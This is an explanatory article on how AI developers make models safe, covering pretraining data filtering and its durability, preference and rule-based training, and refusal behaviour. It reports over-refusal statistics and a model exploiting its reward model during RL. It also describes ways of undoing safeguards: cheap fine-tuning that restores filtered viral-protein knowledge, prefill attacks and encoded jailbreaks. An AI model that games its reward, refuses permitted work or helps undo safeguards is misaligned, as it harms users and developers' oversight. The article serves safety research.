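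The researchers used medicine as the forbidden subject because models small enough for them to train from scratch have no dangerous abilities to measure. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally badly. For the largest model with placeholders, it would take about a 7,000th of the computing they had used. For document filtering, it would take about a 30th. Token filtering slightly worsened performance on biology and hardly affected other subjects. Both methods were more effective in larger models.

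Filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes far more text. A large enough model can still learn the permitted subjects from what remains, but its general performance drops.

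### Protein models

The most direct test of durability since *Deep Ignorance* concerns protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of English text. They are trained to predict hidden amino acids in these sequences. Biologists use them to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen, and many are open-weight. Few have safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in only 1.4% of biological models that are not ordinary language models.

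Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In the strictest version, they removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries in total.

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially for larger models, but barely changed performance on non-viral ones. In a test of how well the models ranked the effects of mutations, going from the smallest model to the largest improved the rank correlation with laboratory results for viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were missing from the training data. For non-viral proteins, the gains were 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. Most of the decline on viral proteins was in one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best.

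The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed from the pretraining data. This restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. Restoring the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, so the cost might become a real obstacle for much bigger ones, but this extrapolates from five sizes with one training run each.

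An attacker may not always need to retrain the whole model. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its pretraining data. Scale AI, describing the research in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025), reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques could recover it.

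### Why the durability results differ

O'Brien and colleagues called filtering state of the art in resisting tampering, but a year later Maiwald and colleagues concluded that it was not durable. A third experiment, in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), gives an even lower figure. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of the corpus for models with up to about a billion parameters, then counted how many tokens of medical articles it took for each model to match an unfiltered one. They also tested combining filtering with a method they call suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which makes it worse at predicting them.

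| Experiment | Level the attacker had to reach | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | The unfiltered model's score on biology questions | Not reached after 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | The unfiltered model's performance on viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens, costing $47–79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering only | The unfiltered model's loss on medical articles | 0.10 million tokens |
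| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | The same | 2.09 million tokens |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team measured. The loss on medical articles is an average over every token, including those that depend on style and common vocabulary, which a model can learn to predict from relatively few articles. Answering an exam question requires knowing a particular fact. A model could therefore match the unfiltered model's loss long before it matched its knowledge, so the figures of 0.10 million and 305 million tokens measure different things.

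O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as the post-training methods they tested, chiefly circuit breaking. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method, by measuring loss on medical articles. In their largest models, filtering documents took about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, and replacing tokens took 13 times as much. So the advantage over unlearning appears in both studies, but its size varies a great deal with the kind of filter and the method it is compared with.

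Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the full fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They describe this as the price of reversing the safeguard, which slightly overstates the result, because the filtered models had not caught up when the run ended. At 10,000 steps, the run is a very long attack by the standards of earlier research, but almost anyone who wants to build a weapon could easily afford it. The largest protein model resisted attack for more tokens than the whole *Deep Ignorance* run used, although an amino acid and a word fragment are hardly equivalent.

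These prices exclude the cost of finding the data. In each experiment, the attacker started with a large, clean set of relevant documents. That is realistic for viral proteins, since most of the sequences are public. An attacker seeking practical knowledge of weapons might struggle to assemble 300 million good tokens, and the EleutherAI team hopes that filtering will remain effective against such attackers. If so, its effectiveness depends partly on who controls access to the data, and Maiwald and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most sensitive sequences.

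The effect of model size is also unclear. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Part of the difference may be that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. Suppression looks promising for larger models, since its advantage over plain filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But even 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data.

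### Filtering for behaviour

Removing bad examples of behaviour has a less obvious effect than removing facts, because a model can put together a harmful answer from harmless text. To study this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world in *Beyond Safe Data* where invented drugs cause good or bad outcomes. Stating that a given drug causes heart failure counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but starting from heart failure and naming a drug that causes it counts as harmful, since this answers someone who wants to hurt another person.

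The researchers removed every harmful statement and trained a small model on the rest. After safety training, the model refused direct requests for harm. But when an attacker supplied the first word of its answer, it named a harmful drug in 30.6% of cases, and this rose to 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. The model had learned that the drug causes heart failure, and could use that fact to name the drug when asked for something that causes heart failure. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings, instead of removing them, raised the two rates to 43% and 62%. When the researchers removed all mention of bad outcomes, the attacks almost stopped working, but accuracy on legitimate questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%.

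Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps the text that filtering would remove and adds safety verdicts to it. A program splits each document into pieces of around 100 words, and a safety classifier adds a short verdict of safe or unsafe after each piece. The document ends after an unsafe verdict. A model that learns to predict such text also learns to assess what it has just written and to stop when the verdict is unsafe. In the artificial world, this reduced the two attacks' success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and the model answered 75% of legitimate questions correctly. The researchers then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web text with verdicts added, and it resisted attacks better than a model with ordinary pretraining and safety training.

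This is a good demonstration that a model can learn something harmful from a corpus that is clean by a reasonable definition. It is weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the harmful inference in the artificial world is about as short as possible. The researchers also assumed that attackers can reach the model only through the developer's interfaces, so the results may not apply to open-weight models.

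Other researchers argue that some toxic text should stay in the training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and increased the share of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, from 0% to 25%. More 4chan text made the raw models more toxic, but also better at recognising toxicity and easier to correct. When the researchers adjusted the models' activations to reduce toxic output, the models trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none, though only up to a certain share of 4chan text.

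Their explanation is that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions in its activations. A rare concept overlaps with unrelated ones, and suppressing it damages them too. With more examples of toxic text, the model learns a more distinct direction for toxicity, which the developer can then suppress with less harm to everything else.

If this held for dangerous knowledge as well, filtering would make refusal training harder. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model that has rarely trained on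 medical words can easily recognise a medical question because the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words, so a model has to learn what makes it toxic. This explanation fits both sets of results, and it would mean that developers should filter hazardous facts much more strictly than toxic language.

### How well the argument for filtering holds

The case for filtering out dangerous knowledge depends on four assumptions: the knowledge is in a small part of the corpus, filters can find it there, a model trained on the rest cannot work out what is missing, and users cannot supply it.

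The first assumption looks sound for narrow factual knowledge. Removing under a tenth of the documents left the *Deep Ignorance* models scoring close to chance, and most of the removed documents were presumably harmless. The assumption looks weaker for broad abilities. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases that happened to appear in English documents. Anthropic later examined filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Removing only the directly relevant information had relatively small effects on what its models could do, and the company expected that a filter wide enough to work would remove a very broad set of biology and chemistry. Anthropic gave few details, so outsiders cannot tell how good the filter was or whether anything replaced the removed text.

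Finding the documents to remove is hard mainly because nobody has a reliable set of correct labels to check a filter against. Chen and colleagues had to make up test documents, and they picked a different filter after seeing the real results. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from scientific papers, and it may well miss the same facts in another language or in slang. Glarou and Jaggi point out that if the same classifier filters the corpus and sorts the test documents, the test can fail to show what the classifier misses.

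In the artificial world of drugs and outcomes, the model worked out in one step what the filter had removed. The results for the protein models were more mixed. Fine-tuning on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, closed 63% of the filtered model's original gap in predicting viral mutations. But when the researchers removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse at those families and mostly kept their performance on the others. This suggests that the models depended on having seen a family and inferred little about it from neighbouring families.

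A commenter on O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, makes the objection more general. A user could describe what a device should do without naming it, and a model that is good at physics and chemistry could design it from first principles. No filter can remove this reasoning ability without making the model less useful elsewhere. The public experiments cannot settle this, because their largest filtered model has 6.9 billion parameters, and leading models in 2026 are far larger and reason much better. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models, but they warn that the trend could reverse once models can learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

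The assumption about users is the weakest. *Deep Ignorance* showed that a filtered model can use a document in its prompt almost as well as an unfiltered one, and many models can now search the web for such documents. In 2025 the researchers argued that this mattered little, because a person who can find the information gains little from having a model read it. O'Brien has changed his mind. He writes that he knows how to code and still gets enormous help from AI agents, so a model can help people who already have the information. He now worries that his paper gave a "too rosy" picture and that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He thinks filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and that aggressive filtering may work only for a time.

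In reply to this sort of pessimism, Rathi and Radford reasonably argue that a model that has to look things up and reason about them at length leaves more evidence for a classifier to detect than one that answers from memory. But the classifier has to be running, and with open weights the user decides whether it is.

### The cost to science

Even when a filter works, a vaccine researcher may want the viral mutation predictions that the filtered protein models got wrong. Anthropic doubted that the lower risk from weapons was worth the loss to beneficial life science, and the objection is serious because the company has an obvious interest in reducing that risk. However, the *Deep Ignorance* models kept most of their general biology knowledge, and replacing the removed documents with other biology documents seems to have prevented much of the damage. But the tests were multiple-choice questions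 at school and college level, which don't measure what a working virologist would lose.

Removing text also has more general drawbacks. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filters for quality rather than hazards, reports that with enough computing power, using no filter can work best. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filtering methods can also remove a historical event or a political viewpoint from what a model knows, and that someone who manipulates public datasets could do this to other developers' models without those developers noticing.

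One proposed compromise is to release the filtered model to the public and offer a second version, which has also learned the removed material, to biologists and others who register and have a legitimate need. The developer need not pretrain twice to do this. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, and they argue that a developer could teach the dual-use material to a filtered model afterwards at reasonable cost. O'Brien and colleagues instead suggest leaving the model filtered and letting trusted users connect it to a database of dual-use documents, which it can use even though it did not learn their contents in training. Maiwald and colleagues describe a third approach, in which training concentrates the sensitive knowledge in a small set of parameters that the developer can delete from the public version.

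All three seem workable for a company that keeps its weights private and can check who its users are, although deciding who qualifies will not be easy. With open-weight models, if a developer can restore the missing knowledge cheaply, so can anyone else with the weights and the documents. Rathi and Radford expect this to be much more expensive for an attacker, but the low cost of the protein models, $79 or less, suggests otherwise, at least where the data is public.

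## Training on labelled conversations

A model trained on filtered data still contains a lot of information that someone could misuse, so developers also train it on how to respond. Suppose a user asks for a full plan for breaking into a house, supposedly for a talk on home security. The developer can train the model to copy a good refusal, train it on which of two answers people preferred, score its answers against written rules, or train it to reason about the rules before it answers. Developers usually combine several of these methods.

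### Copying example answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the label "safe" or "unsafe" never enters the calculation. It only decides which answer the developer puts in the example: a full answer for a permitted request, and a refusal or an offer of other help for a forbidden one. The training program joins the request and the answer into one text, with markers to show who is speaking, and minimises

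L_SFT = −(1/|A|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over positions t in A

where A is the set of token positions in the answer and |A| is how many there are. This is the pretraining loss with the user's words left out of the sum. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, leaving them out means that the model learns to write responses and not requests.

If the model gives the first token of the example refusal a probability of 0.05, that token adds 3.0 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.6, the token adds only 0.51. The same weights handle similar requests, so the model becomes more likely to refuse those too, including harmless ones. The examples therefore also need to include harmless requests that look harmful.

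When a conversation has several assistant turns, the developer can train the model on all of them or only on the last. Reflection AI trained Beam only on the last turn of its safety conversations. An earlier turn can then contain an answer that broke the policy, perhaps one that an attacker inserted. The model learns to stop helping after such an answer and doesn't learn to copy it.

SFT shows the model one good answer but tells it nothing about how bad the alternatives are. For that, developers use comparisons and scores.

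### Learning from preferences

The standard early method comes from InstructGPT, published in 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples, trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning (RL) on 31,000 prompts.

A reward model is a language model that someone has altered to output a single number r(x, y) for a request x and an answer y. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂:

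P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training the reward model minimises −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)) over all the pairs that people judged. Suppose people preferred a refusal over the burglar's plan. If the reward model gives the refusal 2.0 and the plan 0.5, the predicted probability of that preference is 82% and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 18% and the loss 1.70, so training would raise the refusal's score relative to the plan's.

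Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. The reward model can therefore rank two dangerous answers correctly without its scores indicating that both are unacceptable.

RL then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over requests and over the answers that the model writes. The model in training is π, and π_ref is a copy from before RL began. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Without that price, the model may find answers that score well but that people dislike, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Reflection AI ran into this problem when training Beam to be helpful in conversation. In the first version of its recipe, quality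 peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model.

Reflection AI used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL, for Beam. The model writes several answers to the same request, and training makes each one more or less likely according to how its score compares with the group's average. For example, if the model refuses a harmful request in six of eight answers (score 1) and complies in two (score 0), the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each refusal then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.43 ≈ +0.6, and each harmful answer gets −1.7. If all eight answers were refusals, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that request.

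Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation. This method, introduced in 2023, solves the same problem by training the assistant directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Scoring against written rules

The quality of preference data depends on the instructions that annotators get. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators at OpenAI who compared answers about self-harm. Some favoured answers with a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Correcting such a habit usually means paying people to label the data again.

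Their alternative is to score answers against rules during RL:

1. The policy assigns each type of request an ideal response. This can be a brief refusal, a more sympathetic one (for self-harm, say) or compliance.
2. The researchers break each ideal down into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language".
3. A grader model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true.
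4. A weighted sum of these probabilities joins the ordinary helpfulness reward:

R_total = R_help + Σ wᵢφᵢ

The researchers set the weights wᵢ using synthetic answers whose correct ranking they already knew. They labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's prompts. The method needs a capable grader, because average accuracy on the statements was 94% for the largest grader they tried and 44% for the smallest.

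Mu and colleagues compared the models using an F1 score out of 100 that combined safety and usefulness. The rule-based model scored 97.1, and a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. A model trained on human safety feedback scored lower than both, at 91.7. It was about as safe as the rule-based model but refused many more harmless requests.

Anthropic's constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but an AI system applies them to choose between answers, and its choices are used to train a reward model. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the AI system too much discretion, and that details of the rules may be lost when the reward model is trained. Their own rules work very well for specifying how a refusal should sound. It is less clear that true-or-false statements could be used to judge whether a chemistry answer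 is dangerous, and Mu and colleagues tested their rules only on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm.

### Combining helpfulness and safety

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can outweigh some harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm instead. Their annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe across 14 kinds of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a cost model C, which gives harmful answers a score above zero and harmless ones a score below it. Unlike an ordinary reward model, then, C has a meaningful zero point. The aim is to

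maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. To enforce the limit, the training program maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] + d) and keeps adjusting λ, the Lagrange multiplier. When the model's answers exceed the limit on average, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. When they are comfortably within it, λ falls, though never below zero.

The two methods can disagree about the burglary request. With invented scores and d = 0:

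| | Full burglary plan | General overview of weak points in a house |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness R | 9 | 5 |
| Cost C | 4 | −1 |
| Weighted sum with a fixed weight, R − 0.5C | **7** | 5.5 |
| Limit applied to each answer, C ≤ 0 | Not allowed | **Allowed** |
| Lagrangian after λ has risen to 2, R − 2C | 1 | **7** |

The fixed sum favours the full plan, while the limit favours the overview. Raising the fixed weight above 0.8 would also favour the overview, but the developer would have to know that in advance. With a Lagrange multiplier, the training process adjusts the weight automatically.

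However, Dai and colleagues apply the limit to the average cost, because guaranteeing it for every possible answer is too hard. In the example, a model that gave the full plan a fifth of the time would have an average cost of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, which exactly satisfies the limit. Raising d to 1 would rule the plan out here, but no single margin is right for every request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also objects that the method gives no formal guarantee that the finished model satisfies even the average limit. Later variants, listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), require the limit to hold with high probability or constrain the whole distribution of costs. Either is a much better target than an average for rare, severe harms such as weapons.

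In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI scores each response's helpfulness h and safety s from 0 to 1 and rewards the model with h × s. A severe violation has s = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A mild violation can still earn more than a fully compliant response. For example, an overview with slightly too much detail might have h = 0.8 and s = 0.7 and earn 0.56, while a fully compliant one with h = 0.5 and s = 1 earns 0.5.

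### Reasoning about the rules

An assistant trained on preferences or rule-based scores isn't given the text of the policy, so it has to infer the rules from examples or scores derived from it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this makes poor use of the data and leads to badly placed boundaries between what the model allows and refuses. OpenAI's method, used for its o-series reasoning models, teaches the model the text of the policy directly. It starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data, and with requests already sorted into harm categories.

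1. **Generate with the policy in view.** The model receives a request together with the policy for its category, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. **Discard the bad ones.** A judge model that can also read the policy scores the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
3. **Remove the policy.** Each remaining example contains only the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. **Train.** SFT teaches the model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone. RL follows, with a judge that can still read the policy.

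The policy is removed from the training examples so that the model can predict reasoning that cites a rule only if its weights have stored the rule. If the policy stayed in the examples, the model would learn to consult a policy supplied with the request. Removing it also saves computation when the model is in use. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, point out that attaching a full policy to every request would be slow and that the model might overlook part of it.

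OpenAI illustrates the result with an example in which a user sends an encoded request for payment methods that the police can't trace. In its reasoning, the model decodes the message, recognises the trick, recalls the rule on helping with wrongdoing and decides to refuse. People still have to write the policy and categorise the requests, but they don't have to write the reasoning or the answers by hand.

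OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time while refusing fewer harmless requests. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 also differed from those models in other ways, including its ability to reason at length before answering. *STAR-1* (2025) is an open version of the method, with a written policy for each of eight harm categories and 41,000 requests matched to them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety, so long deliberation may not be the main source of the safety gains.

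### How Reflection AI trained Beam

Reflection AI's account of Beam describes safety training at every stage. The released model learned from two other versions of Beam, a safety version that the company calls the "alignment teacher" and a coding and reasoning version that it calls the "agentic teacher". Both teachers started from the same checkpoint. The alignment teacher also learned accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness.

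The alignment teacher's SFT data covered every harm area in the company's policy, with direct harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and harmless requests that look harmful. The company built this data in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, generated prompts that made the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the data for the next round. Dai and colleagues used a similar process in 2023, with researchers attacking the model from the second round on.

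Reflection AI adapted deliberative alignment to write the answers. A model that was given the policy produced several candidates for each request, and a judge discarded those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A separate model then rewrote the reasoning to read as general thinking about safety principles rather than a recitation of the policy, a step that OpenAI does not describe. OpenAI wants its models to recall specific rules, while Reflection AI seems to want its models to reason from the principles behind them. That might work better in cases that the policy does not mention, but it makes it harder to check which rule the model applied.

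Safety examples made up 1.6% of the SFT examples but 0.18% of the tokens, because they were about a ninth as long as the average example. More than half of all SFT examples, such as coding and science problems, were shared with the agentic teacher.

Most of the safety tasks in RL, which kept their 5% weight throughout, were single requests. The rest were longer conversations, jailbreaks, and tasks in which the model uses tools and might take a dangerous action. Reflection AI dropped tasks that the SFT model already handled reliably, which makes sense under GRPO because such tasks teach very little. The judge received different information for each type of task:

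| Task | What the judge saw besides the response |
|---|---|
| Single request | The request |
| Longer conversation | The earlier turns as well |
| Jailbreak | The harmful request that the jailbreak was hiding |
| Tool use | The earlier turns and the unsafe action |

Showing a judge the hidden request helps a lot when an attacker has encoded it or buried it among innocent questions. Without that context, the judge could easily mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one.

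Tasks were scored pass or fail, much as in the company's conversational tests. But there was only one harmless task for every five harmful ones, so a model that refused everything would have passed 83% of the tasks, and one that answered everything would have passed 17%. Reflection AI's separate reward for helpfulness partly offset this incentive to refuse, because it penalised unwarranted refusals. But that reward used ordinary questions on general knowledge and advice, so it probably did little to stop the model refusing harmless requests that look dangerous.

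Reflection AI also studied which behaviours RL strengthens. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share π of the model's answers, and that it scores g standard deviations better than the alternatives. Its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), then grow at a rate proportional to

g · π(1 − π)

A behaviour that makes no difference to the score stays about as common as it was after SFT. A useful but rare behaviour spreads slowly at first. When it appears in 1% of answers, π(1 − π) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at 50%, so it grows about 25 times more slowly. Across 318 training runs, gains predicted from measurements at the start of RL correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. Even a small amount of safety data is worth including in SFT, because RL can strengthen a good refusal only if the model sometimes produces one.

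### What the merge changed

In the last stage, which Reflection AI calls multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers. For each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities with those of one of the teachers and minimises

D_KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_S(v) log(p_S(v) / p_T(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

where p_S and p_T are the two models' probabilities for v as the next token. If the student is equally likely to begin a refusal or an answer, and the teacher would refuse with a probability of 0.9, the divergence is about 0.51. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. All safety tasks went to the alignment teacher, and all coding, mathematics and science tasks to the agentic teacher. The student received no other reward.

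RL had made the alignment teacher refuse more of everything, and the merger partly undid this. The relative changes were +8.3% and then −4.4% for refusing harmful requests, and −10.5% and then +9.9% for answering harmless ones. Working backwards from Beam's published rates gives approximate percentages for each stage, if each change is relative to the stage before:

| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
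|---|---|---|
| Alignment teacher after SFT | about 86% | about 83% |
| Alignment teacher after RL | about 93% | about 74% |
| Released model after the merger | 88.9% | 81.5% |

On this reading, RL made the model refuse seven more of every hundred harmful requests, but also nearly nine more of every hundred harmless ones. The released model kept about two-fifths of the increase in refusals of harmful requests and only about a sixth of the increase for harmless ones, which is a better trade-off than RL alone produced. A developer who cared only about the most severe harms might still prefer the teacher.

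Reflection AI saw the same pattern across its training iterations but does not explain it. The following explanations are inferences from how the merger works.

The student started from the original checkpoint, not from the alignment teacher after RL, and was first trained with SFT on both teachers' data and on answers sampled from both. Its results fell between the alignment teacher's SFT and RL results, as they would if distillation closed only part of the gap to that teacher. The loss also averages over all the tokens in a batch. A refusal may be a few dozen tokens long, while a coding task can run to many thousands, so safety may have influenced the merger even less than its share of the tasks suggests.

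Pathmanathan and Huang offer some support for incomplete transfer. They used SFT to teach smaller models the safety reasoning of larger ones, and found that the students kept some unsafe habits from the original models, meaning the students before this training. The students' unsafe answers were closer to the original models' behaviour than their safe answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers and picked the one whose internal activations were least like the original model's, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. The students learned from fixed examples rather than their own answers, so these findings apply to Beam only by analogy.

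Incomplete transfer alone would not explain why compliance recovered much more fully than refusals weakened. The agentic teacher may be the reason. It learned from tasks that reward completion, and it supervised every technical subject. Harmless questions about malware or chemistry resemble its usual material, so the student may have picked up its readiness to answer. Reflection AI noticed that some habits linked to the agentic teacher's kind of prompt were deeply ingrained in the merged model. The merger also removed the pass-or-fail scoring, which had five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so nothing rewarded the student for refusing more than its teacher did. Repeating the merger with only the alignment teacher would show how much of the recovery comes from the agentic teacher.

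Model size also affects the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In early tests, Reflection AI enlarged the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A larger model can presumably distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, but refusals of harmful requests also fell slightly, so part of the change may be a general shift towards answering.

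### What other developers publish

Yuan and colleagues, whose method OpenAI used for GPT-5, describe the reward in more detail than Reflection AI does. They keep the steps of deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives, rather than just between compliance and refusal. To test this, they trained two otherwise matching models, one on refusals and one on the new method. The new method made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety on plainly malicious ones about the same. Their description of the method does not give safety's share of the training data or the ratio of harmless to harmful requests, so another developer could reproduce the reward but not the data mix.

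OpenAI has published less about the safety training of its open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says in one sentence that the company used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse a wide range of content, resist jailbreaks and follow the order of priority among instructions. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds only that OpenAI used its latest safety algorithms and datasets.

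Reflection AI reports proportions for its safety stage but not the number of examples or rounds, and it doesn't name the models that wrote, judged and rewrote the answers. Following the same recipe with a different judge could produce a quite different model. Mu and colleagues, by contrast, released their code and grading prompts, so others can check what their grader was rewarding.

Beam's changes from stage to stage may be relevant to other models, because merging specialised teachers has become common. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiaomi was the first to document the modern form of the method, for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 combines nine specialists, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each combine more than ten. A developer who merges specialists this way but tests refusals only on the safety specialist could easily overestimate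 how often the released model will refuse.

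## Refusing too little and refusing too much

A model can make two opposite mistakes after safety training. Harmful compliance is helping with a request that the harm policy forbids, and over-refusal is declining one that the policy allows. A single refusal rate doesn't show which mistake a model is making, and the rate depends on what the tester counts as a refusal.

### What counts as a refusal

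A user might ask which household cleaning products give off dangerous gas when mixed, and how much would be harmful. The user might have just cleaned a bathroom and feel dizzy, or might want to hurt a flatmate.

A refusal declines the request and offers nothing of substance. Under Reflection AI's definition, a response is still a refusal if it gives reasons for declining or offers other help without providing it. A pivot helps with something safe instead, such as how to air the room and reach a poison helpline. A partial answer addresses the question but leaves something out, for example by confirming that bleach is dangerous when mixed with other cleaners without giving the quantities.

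Researchers differ in how they score answers that look helpful but withhold the core of what the user wanted. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to reduce mistaken refusals, has its human evaluators count such answers as refusals. OpenAI's researchers instead rate the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4.

| Response to the cleaning question | Reflection AI | *Refuse without Refusal* | Yuan and colleagues (OpenAI) |
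|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | Refused | Refusal | 1 |
| Advice on airing the room, but no answer | Pivoted | Refusal | 2 or 3 |
| Names the danger, omits the quantities | Answered | Refusal, if the quantities were the core of the question | 3 |

Automatic judges also introduce errors. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a small model classified responses to 100 unsafe prompts. Anthropic's models directed users to support services without giving the harmful help, but the judge counted this as engagement, so they appeared to refuse few of the prompts.

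### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI developed safe-completion training, whose reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, to address a problem with refusals. Yuan and colleagues used two wordings to ask o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the more suspicious one. Both answers would have contained the same information, so at least one decision was wrong.

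Under the newer policy, the main question is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". Step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting usually would, and a broad overview usually wouldn't. The model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms, for example. Here is how the two approaches would probably handle the cleaning products:

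| Request | Judging the request | Judging the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products should I never mix? | Full answer | Full answer |
| Which mixtures give off the most gas, and how much is harmful? | Full answer or refusal, depending on how innocent it sounds | Which products to keep apart and what to do after exposure, without quantities |
| The same, from a user who says he wants to poison his flatmate | Refusal | Refusal |

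Safe completion helps with the second request. The dizzy cleaner gets the information they need, and the would-be poisoner gets little beyond the warning on the bottle. But a toxicologist who needs the quantities gets the same partial answer, so she is no better off. The third request shows that intent still matters. OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse a user who states a harmful aim, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

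Safe completion also requires somebody to decide how much detail is too much, because a reader could use a list of products to keep apart to learn which ones to combine. Whether an answer is too detailed is easier to check than a stranger's motives, but for less familiar chemicals it takes an expert.

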